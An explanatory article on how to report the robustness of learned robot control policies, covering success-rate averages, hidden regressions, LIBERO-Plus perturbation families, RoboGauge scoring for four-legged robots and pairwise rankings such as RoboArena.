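# Reporting the robustness of robot control policies condition by condition

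## Robot policies, test conditions and what an average does

A robot control policy is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movement commands. A learned policy is trained on demonstrations by a human operator or through practice in a simulator. A policy's robustness is its ability to keep working when the physical setting changes, such as when the floor is slicker, the ramp steeper, the load heavier or the room dimmer. Developers usually test a policy in many settings and publish only the average success rate across them. That average can hold steady or even rise while the policy gets worse in one of the settings. Researchers disagree about what to publish instead of the average or alongside it.

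### Policies, trials and success rates

A policy that has learned to move a book computes each command from new observations throughout the task, rather than playing back a recorded motion. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) therefore describes the learned behaviour as a mapping from situations to actions. Many recent policies for robot arms are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and output the arm's movements.

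A trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one attempt at a task from start to finish. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot passes the task's success test. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) call it the dominant metric in the field, and complain that papers often report it with little or no information about the number of trials, how each one started, or what counted as success. Leaving out what counted as success matters because people can score the same trial differently. Three of these researchers once watched a robot pour ice from a cup into a sink, hesitate with the cup above the table, put it down and tip it over. Two scored the trial a failure and the third a success. They now recommend that someone write out the full test beforehand and that a different person do the scoring.

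A condition is one fixed test setting, for example a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4. The nominal condition is the unperturbed one, normally the setting most like the training data. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the Toyota Research Institute (TRI LBM Team, 2025) tested each policy under nominal and deliberately shifted conditions, with 50 physical trials, or in most cases 200 simulated ones, for every combination of task, policy and condition. The team puts little weight on absolute success rates, because the same policy scores lower when the range of starting positions is wider. The researchers therefore made their tasks hard on purpose, aiming for success around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see.

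Even the nominal condition can change unintentionally. One of the policies that Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested folded a shirt in 13 of 20 trials from four fixed starting arrangements. After the lab was reorganised, it succeeded in 0 of 8 trials from the same four. The team could suspect the surroundings, rather than unlucky starting arrangements, only because it had used the same arrangements in both sets of trials.

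What counts as success also depends on the robot's body. An arm's task usually has an end state that someone can check, such as a bowl on a plate, while a legged robot's task is mostly to keep going. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, trained a policy for a 12 kg four-legged robot with no camera. The policy received joint angles and speeds, the tilt of the body and four foot-contact signals, and sent out twelve target joint angles a hundred times a second. The researchers measured its success rate, the time before a fall and the distance covered; one physical test was to walk three metres with a weight on its back. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, add measures of how closely the robot follows a commanded velocity, how level it stays and how smoothly its motors work. For terrain, they count a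 difficulty level as passable when the robot reaches a target position in more than 80% of trials. A success rate for walking therefore depends on a distance, a time limit or a threshold that the evaluator chose, so two benchmarks with different cut-offs can give the same gait different rates.

### LIBERO and its four task suites

Much of the evidence on policies for robot arms comes from LIBERO, a simulated set of table-top tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built it to study how a robot that learns tasks one after another carries knowledge from old tasks to new ones, and researchers later used it to test robustness. Each of the 130 tasks has a written instruction, a range of starting layouts, 50 human demonstrations and a goal written as logical statements about the objects (the bowl is on the plate, the drawer is open). A trial succeeds when every statement in the goal is true.

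The tasks fall into four suites. LIBERO-Spatial has ten tasks in which the robot must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two bowls that differ only in position. In the ten tasks of LIBERO-Object, the robot picks up and places a different object each time. LIBERO-Goal keeps the objects and their layout fixed across ten tasks and changes only what the robot should do with them. LIBERO-100 mixes all three kinds of variation, and its makers split it into 90 short tasks, LIBERO-90, and ten long ones, LIBERO-Long, which some papers call LIBERO-10. In recent papers, "the four suites" normally refers to Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, which have 40 tasks in total.

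The official protocol runs 50 trials on each of those 40 tasks, or 2,000 per policy. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, describe the benchmark as close to saturation, with several models at or above about 97%. They also reached a 91.7% success rate without training a policy, using a program that looks up the demonstration frames most similar to what the robot currently sees and blends the actions that followed them. A high nominal rate on LIBERO is therefore weak evidence that a policy can handle anything beyond its demonstrations, which is one reason researchers have turned to perturbed versions of the same tasks.

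*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is one such version, which alters the robot's hardware and set-up but leaves the tasks unchanged. It has eleven perturbation families, each a group of conditions that change the same factor, such as camera position, table height or the strength with which the arm executes commands. Each family has five severity levels, from everyday drift to a markedly different set-up. Across the suites, there are 210 perturbed conditions and four nominal ones, each with 500 trials. The average success rate over eight models and all families was 93.2% under nominal conditions, 84.5% at the second severity level and 76.7% at the third.

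### How friction, slope, payload and light reach a policy

Cui and colleagues sort perturbations by whether they directly change the camera image when the arm and objects stay in place. They call a perturbation latent if it does not, and a policy can detect it only from how the robot then moves or from sensor readings of the robot's own body.

Friction limits how hard a foot or fingertip can push along a surface before it slips, so the same joint command moves the robot a shorter distance on an oily floor. On a slope, part of the robot's weight pulls it downhill, and the legs must resist that pull with every step. Payload adds weight that the motors must hold up and swing, so joints may stop short of the angles the policy commanded. Lighting changes the brightness, colour, highlights and shadows in the camera image but doesn't affect the mechanics.

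Friction, slope and payload affect how a robot's actual motion differs from the commanded motion. Kumar and colleagues used this difference to train a second network, which can estimate the effect of friction, load and similar factors from the last half second of commands and joint readings. This method doesn't help a policy that misreads a dim image, and lighting doesn't affect a policy without a camera, like theirs. There is little reason to expect one policy to handle all four factors equally well, or to expect retraining to shift its performance on all four in the same direction.

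### The arithmetic of an average

Suppose an evaluator measures a success rate sₖ for each perturbation family k and gives that family a weight wₖ, with weights that add up to 1. The aggregate score is

S = Σ wₖsₖ

and as long as the weights stay fixed, the change in the score between two versions of a policy is the weighted sum of the changes in the families:

ΔS = Σ wₖΔsₖ

If the score for one family of weight w falls by d points, it lowers the overall score by wd points. The other families have a combined weight of 1 − w, so they cancel the loss if they rise by wd/(1 − w) points on average. This rise is d/3 points with four equally weighted families and d/6 with seven.

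Here is an invented example with four equally weighted families, each starting at 80%.

| Family | Old policy | New policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | 80% | 62% | −18 |
| Slope | 80% | 84% | +4 |
| Payload | 80% | 86% | +6 |
| Lighting | 80% | 92% | +12 |
| Mean | 80% | 81% | +1 |

According to the formula, the mean would have stayed the same if the other three families had risen by an average of 6 points. They rose by about 7.3, so the mean went up by a point even though the policy lost 18 points on friction. Anyone who read only the mean would judge the new policy slightly better and deploy it on wet floors. This is a hidden regression, meaning a fall in one family that the aggregate score does not show. The arithmetic establishes only that this can happen, and published results are needed to determine how often it happens in real policy updates.

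A family at 97% can gain at most 3 points, so if the other three were all at 97%, they could offset a fall of at most 9 points on friction. Families in the middle of the scale can gain far more, and many families are in that range under perturbation.

Evaluators often set the weights without meaning to. If a benchmark pools all its trials, each family's weight is its share of the trials. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested VLAs on LIBERO tasks under seven perturbation families. For OpenVLA-OFT, an open VLA, the seven family rates have a plain mean of 71.4%, but the reported total is 69.6%. Unequal numbers of tasks per family would produce this kind of gap. The gap is small here, but readers need the weights to work out how far one family's rate could fall unnoticed.

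So far the weights have stayed fixed. When they change between two tests, the average can move in the opposite direction from every group in it. Another invented case: a policy runs 50 easy trials at 90% and 50 hard ones at 40%, and averages 65%. Its successor runs 80 easy trials at 85% and 20 hard ones at 35%, and averages 75%. The successor is 5 points worse on the easy trials and 5 points worse on the hard ones, and its average is 10 points higher. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Splitting the change into two parts shows where it comes from:

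ΔS = Σ wₖ′Δsₖ + Σ Δwₖsₖ

where wₖ′ is the new weight. The first sum is the change in the policy, −5 points. The second is the change in the mix, +15 points, because 30% of the trials moved from a group at 40% to a group at 90%. Had the evaluator kept the old half-and-half mix, the successor would have averaged 60%, and the decline would have been plain.

Evaluators can change the mix of test conditions for legitimate reasons. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, tested a scripted controller, which follows programmed steps, on a simulated arm that picks up and places objects. Over 10,000 trials spread across the full ranges of friction, object mass and six other parameters, it succeeded 33.3% of the time. Kim then ran 10,000 more trials with the same controller in the regions where success had been middling, to learn more about them, and the rate was 63.9%. With physical robots, the mix can also change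 by chance. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two shirt-folding policies, which succeeded 72% and 80% of the time, by testing each five times from each of the same five starting arrangements. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If one policy had been tested mostly from easy starts and the other mostly from hard ones, the team could have concluded that one was far better.

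### Absolute drop and retained share

There are two common ways to report how much a changed condition reduces a policy's success. The absolute drop is the nominal success rate minus the rate under the changed condition, in percentage points. The retained share is the fraction of nominal successes that still succeed when the condition changes. In the first round of tests by Fei and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 97.1% of trials under nominal conditions and 85.8% under changed lighting, an absolute drop of 11.3 points. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 88.4%, which is an upper limit on the retained share. The retained share itself may be lower.

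The difference comes from trials that fail under the nominal condition and succeed under the changed one. To count them, an evaluator has to run both conditions from the same starting states and compare the trials pair by pair. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), which measures how a mirror in the scene affects robot policies, matches object layouts and random seeds across conditions. *Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) pairs the trials of two policies and classifies each pair as rescued, kept, harmed or still failed. The same categories can be used to compare two conditions. A kept pair succeeds in both, a harmed pair only under the nominal condition, and a rescued pair only under the changed one. The retained share is kept/(kept + harmed). It excludes rescued pairs, although they raise the success rate under the changed condition.

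Two unpaired success rates give only a range for the retained share, the fraction of nominal successes that still succeed under the changed condition. If a is the nominal rate and b the rate under the changed condition, the lower bound is (a + b − 1)/a, or 0 if that is negative, and the upper bound is b/a, or 1 if that exceeds 1. For OpenVLA-OFT under changed lighting, the range is 85% to 88%, so using b/a as the retained share does little harm. For a policy that drops from 50% to 40%, the range is 0 to 80%, so we can tell almost nothing from the two rates about whether the same trials still succeed. Quoting a retained share for deliberately hard tasks, like those of the TRI LBM Team, requires paired trials.

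Absolute drop can also mislead, because a policy cannot lose more than its nominal success rate. When Fei and colleagues moved the camera, the older OpenVLA model fell from 76.5% to 1.1%, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT without its wrist camera fell from 95.3% to 16.8%. OpenVLA had the slightly smaller drop, 75.4 points against 78.5, but it almost never succeeded after the change, while the other model still completed about one task in six. Publishing the nominal rate beside the drop is enough to keep readers from concluding that OpenVLA was more robust.

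### Four positions on what to report

Some researchers combine all results into one score. Wu and colleagues, for example, average over nine randomised variations of the robot and its surroundings, then over seven terrains. Others publish a separate success rate for each perturbation family because, as Fei and colleagues argue, headline success rates often hide serious weaknesses. Others judge a policy by its result in the worst condition. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, make this result the target of robust reinforcement learning, and *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method* (2022) estimates it as the minimum average reward per trial across a set of physical parameter values. Still others vary several parameters together and map where success gives way to failure, as Kim did by charting the boundary across friction and object mass at which the success rate is 50%.

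## The case for one score across all conditions

A developer who has trained twenty versions of a policy can put only one of them on the robot. To choose it, the developer has to rank them, and a table of results by condition gives a ranking only if the same version comes top in every row, which seldom happens. When Fei and colleagues ran ten existing VLAs through LIBERO-Plus, seven came first or tied for first in at least one perturbation family. UniVLA, for example, led when the arm started in an unusual pose but came seventh overall. If each developer could pick which row to advertise, seven could truthfully claim a robustness record. Agreeing on one scoring formula before the tests removes most of that freedom.

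If conditions are weighted by how often they occur in the robot's work, the average score is the chance that a randomly chosen job succeeds. A robot with a score of 80% will then complete about 800 of every 1,000 jobs. An operator for whom every failure is equally bad can choose between two policies using this score alone.

Pooling trials also makes small differences easier to detect. With 50 trials in one family of conditions and a true success rate of 70%, the estimate has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Averaging seven such families reduces the standard error to about 2.4 points. In *DIVA*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) modified OpenVLA-OFT to give less weight to parts of the image that don't matter for the task, and its LIBERO-Plus total rose from 69.6 to 72.6. That total pools 10,030 test variants, and its standard deviation over five random seeds was only 0.43 points. A three-point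 gain is clear at that scale, whereas 50 trials in a single family would have provided almost no information about it.

### How RoboGauge scores a walking robot

RoboGauge, the scoring suite that Wu and colleagues built for four-legged robots, combines the results of thousands of simulated runs into one score. They train policies in the Isaac Gym simulator and score them in another, MuJoCo, so that exploiting quirks of the training simulator doesn't raise a policy's score.

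The suite has seven terrains: flat ground, waves, obstacles, and slopes and stairs in two directions each. All except flat ground come in ten difficulty levels, with slopes from 8.4° to 29.7° and stair steps from 8 to 23 cm. Each terrain also comes in nine randomised settings. Wu and colleagues say the randomisation covers friction, payload, motor delay and sensor noise, but they list values only for friction. Those values are nine coefficients from 0.2 to 1.0, so the settings seem to differ mainly in friction. The three lowest coefficients are below the policies' training range of 0.5 to 1.5.

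In every setting, the robot has to follow top-speed commands with sudden stops, switch abruptly between diagonal velocities, and walk to a target. Eight metrics, each scaled from 0 to 1, measure its performance. The paper sometimes refers to six metrics, but its formula uses eight. Two measure how closely the robot follows the commanded linear and turning velocities. The others cover motor power, joint limits, sideways tilt, smoothness of torque, balance over the feet, and how close the feet are to slipping.

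For each of the three motion goals, the suite averages only the lowest half of the scores, which keeps easy commands from lifting the result. It then combines the eight metrics in a weighted geometric mean, called the quality score:

Q = (Π mₖ^wₖ)^(1/Σwₖ)

Q is a weighted geometric mean of eight metrics, with weight 2 for metrics of task completion and weight 1 for the rest. Because a geometric mean multiplies its terms, a zero on any metric makes Q zero. A low score above zero reduces Q less severely. For example, suppose all eight metrics are at 0.8 and the two velocity metrics are the ones with double weight. If one of the other metrics falls to 0.1, Q drops from 0.80 to 0.65, whereas a weighted arithmetic mean would drop to 0.73.

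The suite then runs a binary search for L, the hardest level the policy can pass. It moves up after a pass and down after a failure until it finds the limit. Each level has five runs and a pass mark of more than 80%, so the policy must succeed in all five. A flow chart by Wu and colleagues gives the pass mark as "≥ 80%" instead, which would allow one failure. A policy with a true success rate of 80% passes a level 33% of the time under the strict rule and 74% of the time under the lenient one. The search also skips levels, so it can miss a failure on a level easier than the one it ends on.

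The score for one terrain in one setting is

S = α(L − 1) + βQ

with α = 0.09 and β = 0.19. A policy that passes level 10 with perfect quality scores 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. Perfect quality is worth about two levels, so a smooth walk at level 5 (Q = 0.9, S = 0.531) just beats a rough one at level 6 (Q = 0.4, S = 0.526).

This formula also limits the effect of the earlier safeguards. Averaging the lowest half and taking a geometric mean both resist masking, but they affect only Q, which accounts for at most 0.19 of the score. The fall from 0.8 to 0.1 in the example above would lower S by less than 0.03, about a third of one difficulty level.

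The last two steps, the plain averages over settings and then terrains, do not prevent masking. Each of the 63 combinations makes up 1/63 of the final score. A policy that lost four levels on ascending stairs at a friction coefficient of 0.2 would lose 0.006 overall. An average gain of less than a tenth of a level in the other combinations that have levels would cancel the loss.

### RoboGauge's results in simulation

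Wu and colleagues scored their own policy against CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ, three earlier methods for robots without cameras. Their policy's network blends the outputs of several specialist subnetworks. They trained each method three times and kept the version with the highest score. In their results, "forward" and "backward" presumably mean up and down.

| Terrain | Wu and colleagues' policy | CTS | HIM | DreamWaQ |
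|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.663 | 0.592 | 0.621 | 0.620 |
| Waves | 0.579 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.491 |
| Slope, forward | 0.551 | 0.521 | 0.457 | 0.373 |
| Slope, backward | 0.553 | 0.491 | 0.537 | 0.564 |
| Stairs, forward | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.514 | 0.542 |
| Stairs, backward | 0.744 | 0.617 | 0.693 | 0.633 |
| Obstacles | 0.835 | 0.521 | 0.418 | 0.315 |
| Final score | 0.671 | 0.579 | 0.538 | 0.505 |

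The final scores rank the policies clearly, and first place looks safe because the winner leads on six of the seven terrains. Second place is more doubtful because CTS beats HIM by 0.041 overall, but HIM does better on flat ground, backward slopes and backward stairs. Forward stairs alone account for 0.033 of the gap. An operator whose robot mostly comes down stairs would choose the wrong policy of the two by relying on the total score. DreamWaQ is last overall but has the best result on backward slopes, though its lead of 0.011 is small compared with the spread of about 0.1 in each policy's score there.

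The four policies weren't tested in quite the same way, either. HIM and DreamWaQ cannot use speed ranges that vary by terrain, so Wu and colleagues capped the commands for those two policies at 1 m/s, in both training and scoring. The other two had to follow commands of up to 2 m/s. Slower commands are easier to follow, which should have helped HIM and DreamWaQ. A fixed formula limits how evaluators can add up results, but they still have to decide what each policy must do. Here, the people who designed the score also designed the winning policy and used the score to guide its training.

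Alongside the average score, Wu and colleagues chart the highest level each policy reached at different friction coefficients. Their policy stayed ahead over the whole range on waves, slopes, stairs and obstacles. This breakdown is good evidence that the policy doesn't fall behind on slippery ground, which its average score of 0.671 couldn't show on its own.

### RoboGauge against the real robot

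To test whether the metrics match reality, Wu and colleagues took a policy that had done well in training but much worse on the physical robot, a Unitree Go2. The robot walked on flat ground and 10 cm stairs while twelve motion-capture cameras tracked markers on its body. The researchers compared the robot's values for six of the eight metrics with those from each simulator. RoboGauge's average errors were 0.056 for tracking metrics, 0.012 for safety and 0.012 for quality, compared with 0.088, 0.033 and 0.038 for the training simulator.

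The tracking figure is an average that hides RoboGauge's weakness on linear velocity, where its error relative to reality was about four times the training simulator's (0.087 against 0.022). On turning velocity, RoboGauge was much closer to reality than the simulator, with an error of 0.024 against 0.155, and it still did better on five of the six metrics. But the check covered only one policy, so it cannot establish that the suite ranks different policies correctly. It also left out the difficulty level, which supplies up to 0.81 of the score.

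Hardware tests of several policies bear more directly on the order.

| Policy | RoboGauge score | Withstood sideways pulls of 80–100 N | Slippery tile stairs | Climbed a 30 cm obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' policy | 0.671 | 18/20 | 85/85 | 17/20 |
| CTS | 0.579 | 11/20 | 18/85 | 0/20 |
| HIM | 0.538 | 8/20 | 24/85 | 0/20 |
| DreamWaQ | 0.505 | 7/20 | 12/85 | 0/20 |
| Robot's built-in controller | – | 5/20 | 85/85 | 0/20 |

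The policy with the best score in simulation also did best on the physical robot, and the results for sideways pulls rank the policies in the same order as the scores. On the stairs, which had a friction coefficient of 0.38, HIM got further than CTS despite its lower score. Wu and colleagues call all these figures survival rates, but they also write that their policy finished "the 85 steps" 17 seconds faster than the built-in controller, so the 85 almost certainly counts stair steps. A single fall can end the count, so steps in one climb are not independent trials, and HIM's lead of six steps could be due to one slip.

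If the reversal is real, a row for stairs would not have shown it. In simulation, CTS scored far above HIM on forward stairs, 0.746 to 0.514, averaged over nine friction values. Only the results for stairs at a friction of about 0.4 could have indicated it. The built-in controller's rank depended more clearly on the task, since it was the worst of the five under sideways pulls and tied for the best on the stairs.

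### Rankings from paired comparisons

RoboGauge needs a simulator and a fixed list of conditions, but the other main way to get a single ranking needs neither. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets evaluators at seven universities choose their own scenes and tasks for the same type of robot arm. A central server assigns an evaluator two policies without revealing which they are. The evaluator writes an instruction, runs one policy, restores the scene as closely as possible and runs the other. They then give each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, say which they preferred, and explain why.

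A standard way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B at

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

A lead of 1 in ability means a 73% chance of winning. The model treats all comparisons as if they took place under identical conditions, and here they didn't: a task that is hopeless for both policies reveals little about either. Atreya and colleagues therefore added hidden types of task, t:

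P(A beats B) = Σ νₜ σ(θ_A + ψ_A,ₜ − τₜ)(1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_B,ₜ − τₜ))

Policy A wins when it can do the task and policy B cannot. The share of tasks of type t is νₜ, their difficulty is τₜ, and ψ is a policy's particular strength or weakness on that type. The model can therefore represent a policy that is good in general but bad at one kind of task. But the types are inferred from wins and losses alone, so they have no labels, and a reader can't look up which one corresponds to a dim room.

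RoboArena collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To build a reference ranking, evaluators also ran the other five policies on every task, for a total of 4,284 trials. The pairwise rankings were closer to this reference than those from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The evaluation somewhat favored the pairwise rankings, because they were based on the same tasks as the reference, while the conventional test used different ones. Still, NVIDIA already compares its simulated RoboLab leaderboard with RoboArena, and reports that the order of policies correlates strongly with RoboArena's ratings.

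Pairing two policies on the same scene prevents either from winning by drawing easier starts, a problem from the first section that could have affected the comparison of shirt-folding policies by Kress-Gazit and colleagues. But pairing doesn't settle how much each condition should count. Each condition's weight still depends on which scenes the evaluators happened to set up, and Atreya and colleagues list the difficulty of varying a single condition, such as the camera angle, as a limitation.

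Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RoboColosseum*, extended the method to 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, factories and food courts. They compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI models on several kinds of robot. Their rating uses successes instead of preferences and estimates each task's difficulty along with each policy's ability. Two failures on the same task count as evidence that the task is hard, and the starting guess for difficulty is an evaluator's rating from 1 to 10.

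The best practical argument for pooling is that separate rankings would take much more testing. In their data, a random subset of about 1,123 comparisons was enough, on average, to put 90% of the pairs of models in the same order as the full data. Reaching 95% took about 4,755. Choosing the most informative pairs reduced the number needed for 90% to between 400 and 500. Producing an equally stable ranking for each of several perturbation families would multiply these numbers, and every comparison requires two physical trials and a person to reset the scene.

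Some results in the same study also cast doubt on a universal order. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating on the Franka arm, while Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest on two other robots. Among the VLAs, π0.5 came last of five on the Franka without extra training and first after fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations per task, although Nguyen and colleagues warn that the two tests also used different tasks and starting checkpoints. A ranking also shows only relative performance. MolmoAct2 had the highest estimated rating of the five VLAs in all six task categories, yet it completed only 6% to 13% of its trials in each. An operator could use the ranking to choose which VLA to try first, but would need the success rates to see that none was ready for work.

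### Who sets the weights

The usual objection to a single score is that its weights are arbitrary. Feng and colleagues confirm that LIBERO-Plus weights families by their number of variants, which gives OpenVLA-OFT a total of 69.6. Weighting the families equally would give 71.4, a difference of 1.8 points.

| Family | Variants | Weight in the total | OpenVLA-OFT's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 1,599 | 15.9% | 56.4% |
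| Robot's starting pose | 1,550 | 15.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 1,537 | 15.3% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 11.4% | 88.7% |
| Background | 1,076 | 10.7% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 1,601 | 16.0% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 15.2% | 74.2% |

The gap arises because lighting and background, the two families where the policy does best, have the fewest variants. Fei and colleagues started with equal numbers in each family, then removed the variants that all or most of their baseline models could solve. The weight of lighting in the total therefore depends partly on how easily those models solved the lighting variants, and not at all on how often the light changes in a kitchen or a warehouse.

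Fei and colleagues list eleven policies, including one they retrained on perturbed data, and weighting the perturbation families equally leaves all eleven in the same order. Larger changes to the weights do reorder them. For example, an operator whose arm always starts from the same pose could give no weight to perturbations of the starting pose. With equal weights on the other six families, the version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four LIBERO suites together rises from 69.9% to 77.9%. It overtakes RIPT-VLA, a version with added reinforcement learning, which rises from 70.2% to 76.8%. π0 also moves ahead of the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera, 64.5% to 61.9%. The top policy stays the same, but an operator choosing within either pair would now choose differently.

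Defenders of the single score can reply that weights don't have to be arbitrary. An operator can take them from deployment records and declare them before testing. Take the invented policy update from the first section, which lost 18 points on friction and gained 4, 6 and 12 on slope, payload and lighting. Let friction have weight w and the other three share the rest equally. The change in the score is then

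ΔS = −18w + (22/3)(1 − w)

which is zero at w ≈ 0.29. If more than 29% of the work falls under slippery floors, the operator should keep the old policy, and otherwise the new one is better on average. The argument about weights has become a question that a maintenance log can answer. If failures differ in cost, the operator can multiply each family's failure rate by the cost of a failure there, and compare expected losses instead.

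The reply is sound, but current scores make little use of it. RoboGauge weights terrains equally, LIBERO-Plus's weights result from a filter, and RoboArena's depend on what researchers chose to try. Real conditions also overlap, since a ramp can be wet and dark at once, so a share of work can't always be assigned to a single family. Rare conditions get small weights by design, a problem that minimum scores are meant to address. Operators can apply their own weights only if the developer has published the result for each family.

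## The case for one result per perturbation family

GR00T-N1.7 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0, VLAs from NVIDIA and Xiaomi, have similar average scores on LIBERO-Plus but fail under different kinds of perturbation. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran both policies through the benchmark three times and averaged the results over six of its seven perturbation families, leaving out the wording of instructions. GR00T-N1.7 averaged 75.1% and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 averaged 73.9%.

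| Condition | GR00T-N1.7 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Camera position | 64.4% | 40.2% |
| Robot's starting pose | 38.4% | 55.6% |
| Lighting | 94.9% | 94.5% |
| Background | 93.7% | 90.4% |
| Image noise | 84.4% | 86.8% |
| Object layout | 74.9% | 75.9% |
| Mean of the six families | 75.1% | 73.9% |

An operator who expects people to knock the camera should prefer GR00T-N1.7, and one who can't control where the arm starts should prefer Xiaomi's model. Wang and colleagues list the Xiaomi result as awaiting verification, but the gaps of 24 and 17 points are much larger than the spread between runs in those two families, which was under 2 points.

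People who favour reporting by family want a table like this for every policy. Fei and colleagues object that coarse results don't reveal when and how a policy fails. Wang and colleagues refuse to combine their results into one score because they see no objective way to weigh nominal success against robustness, sensitivity to wording, speed or memory use. They advise readers who care about robustness to look at the success rate under each perturbation and its drop from the nominal rate.

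Such a table can help operators decide where not to deploy a robot and engineers decide what data to collect next. For example, when Fei and colleagues retrained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations that included new camera positions, its success rate under camera perturbations rose from 55.6% to 92.8%.

### Factor World and the new countertop

Earlier researchers had found that a new kitchen countertop hurt a policy more than new distractor objects did. But Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation* that a new countertop can differ in both appearance and height, so the result didn't show which of the two caused the problem. They therefore changed one factor at a time.

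Their physical robot picked up six household objects from the top of a cabinet. The researchers shone coloured LED lights on the scene, added unfamiliar objects, turned the robot's head to shift its camera, and covered either the cabinet top or the wall behind it with patterned paper. The policy succeeded in 91.7% of trials under nominal conditions, 88.9% with new backgrounds, 83.3% with new lighting, 80.6% with new distractors, 52.8% with new table textures and 45.8% with new camera angles. The same patterned paper lowered the success rate by about 3 percentage points on the wall and 39 on the cabinet top. A test that changed both surfaces at once would have mixed the two effects.

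With 12 trials per setting and two or three settings per factor, the difference between lighting and distractors could be chance, but the difference between wall and table is too large for that. The camera result is probably because all the training demonstrations came from a robot with its head at one fixed angle, so an engineer would know to vary that angle in the next round of data collection.

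Xie and colleagues also built Factor World, a simulated benchmark with 11 adjustable factors and 19 tasks. They studied seven of the factors on three tasks. For each test, they drew 100 new values of a factor and reported how many percentage points the success rate fell from its level in the training environments. The drop roughly doubled as they widened the range of camera and table positions from 2.5 to 7.5 cm either side of the original. A family's result is therefore hard to interpret without the range that produced it. Increasing the number of training environments from 5 to 100 cut the largest drop from about 40 points to under 10.

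### Building a family test, with LIBERO-Plus as the example

Later benchmarks, including The Colosseum, also isolate factors. LIBERO-Plus does this for the 40 LIBERO tasks and is now the most convenient example of the whole procedure.

The evaluator starts by listing everything that could change between the lab and the place of use. For LIBERO-Plus, Fei and colleagues reviewed earlier benchmarks and made sure their list covered each kind of input a VLA receives: images, the robot's own state and the instruction. The evaluator then groups the factors so that each family has one physical cause. LIBERO-Plus has seven such families.

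| Family | What changes | Published range |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position | Distance, position around the scene, orientation | 1.01 to 2 times the original distance; 15° to 75° around the scene; 2° to 10° of rotation |
| Starting pose | The arm's initial joint angles | 0.1 to 0.5, with no unit |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | No range; sample images include diffuse-light values from 0.375 to 1.218 |
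| Image noise | Motion, Gaussian, zoom and glass blur; fog | Five strengths of each |
| Background | Room surfaces, work surface | 950 textures for the room |
| Object layout | Extra objects, the target's position and orientation | 416 possible extra objects |
| Instruction wording | Irrelevant detail, indirect descriptions, added reasoning | Rewrites by a language model |

Fei and colleagues count 21 components across the families, although their appendix describes only 20. They generated 500 variants for each family in each of the four suites, 14,000 in all. After they filtered out the easy ones and balanced the rest across components, 10,030 remained.

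Within a family, the evaluator changes one factor and keeps the task, the objects, the success test and the starting states the same. When that factor is the layout, the instruction must still describe the right object. For example, if the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box, Fei and colleagues can move the bowl but must keep it next to the box.

Matching starting states also lets the evaluator pair the trials and count those that a perturbation harmed or rescued. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of long household tasks, does this and warns against treating rescued trials as evidence that a perturbation makes a policy more robust.

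Severity levels should correspond to values of a physical quantity, such as degrees of camera rotation, so that an operator can find the level that matches the workplace. LIBERO-Plus does this for image noise, where Gaussian blur has a standard deviation of 1 at the lowest strength and 10 at the highest.

The evaluator also has to confirm that every condition is still solvable. Fei and colleagues created training data by replaying LIBERO's recorded demonstrations in altered scenes and keeping the runs that still succeeded. Replaying demonstrations can also validate a test. If only the image or the wording has changed, the recorded motion should still complete the task, so the mechanics can't explain a policy's failure. If the target has moved or the arm starts elsewhere, the recording no longer applies, and the evaluator needs a motion planner that is given the position of everything in the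 scene. The filter Fei and colleagues describe removed variants that were too easy, but not ones that might be impossible.

A replayed motion can succeed even when the goal is hidden from the camera, so visibility needs a separate check. With the camera twice as far away or swung 75° around the scene, the arm could hide the bowl. A failure would then reveal little about the policy, since no policy could find the bowl from that image.

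Publishing a perturbation family's exact parameters prevents its name from misleading readers. The "Robot" family in LIBERO-Plus changes only the robot's initial joint angles, but Wang and colleagues describe it as changing the robot's "appearance or embodiment". Someone relying on that description could conclude that GR00T-N1.7's 38.4% measures how well it performs with a different arm.

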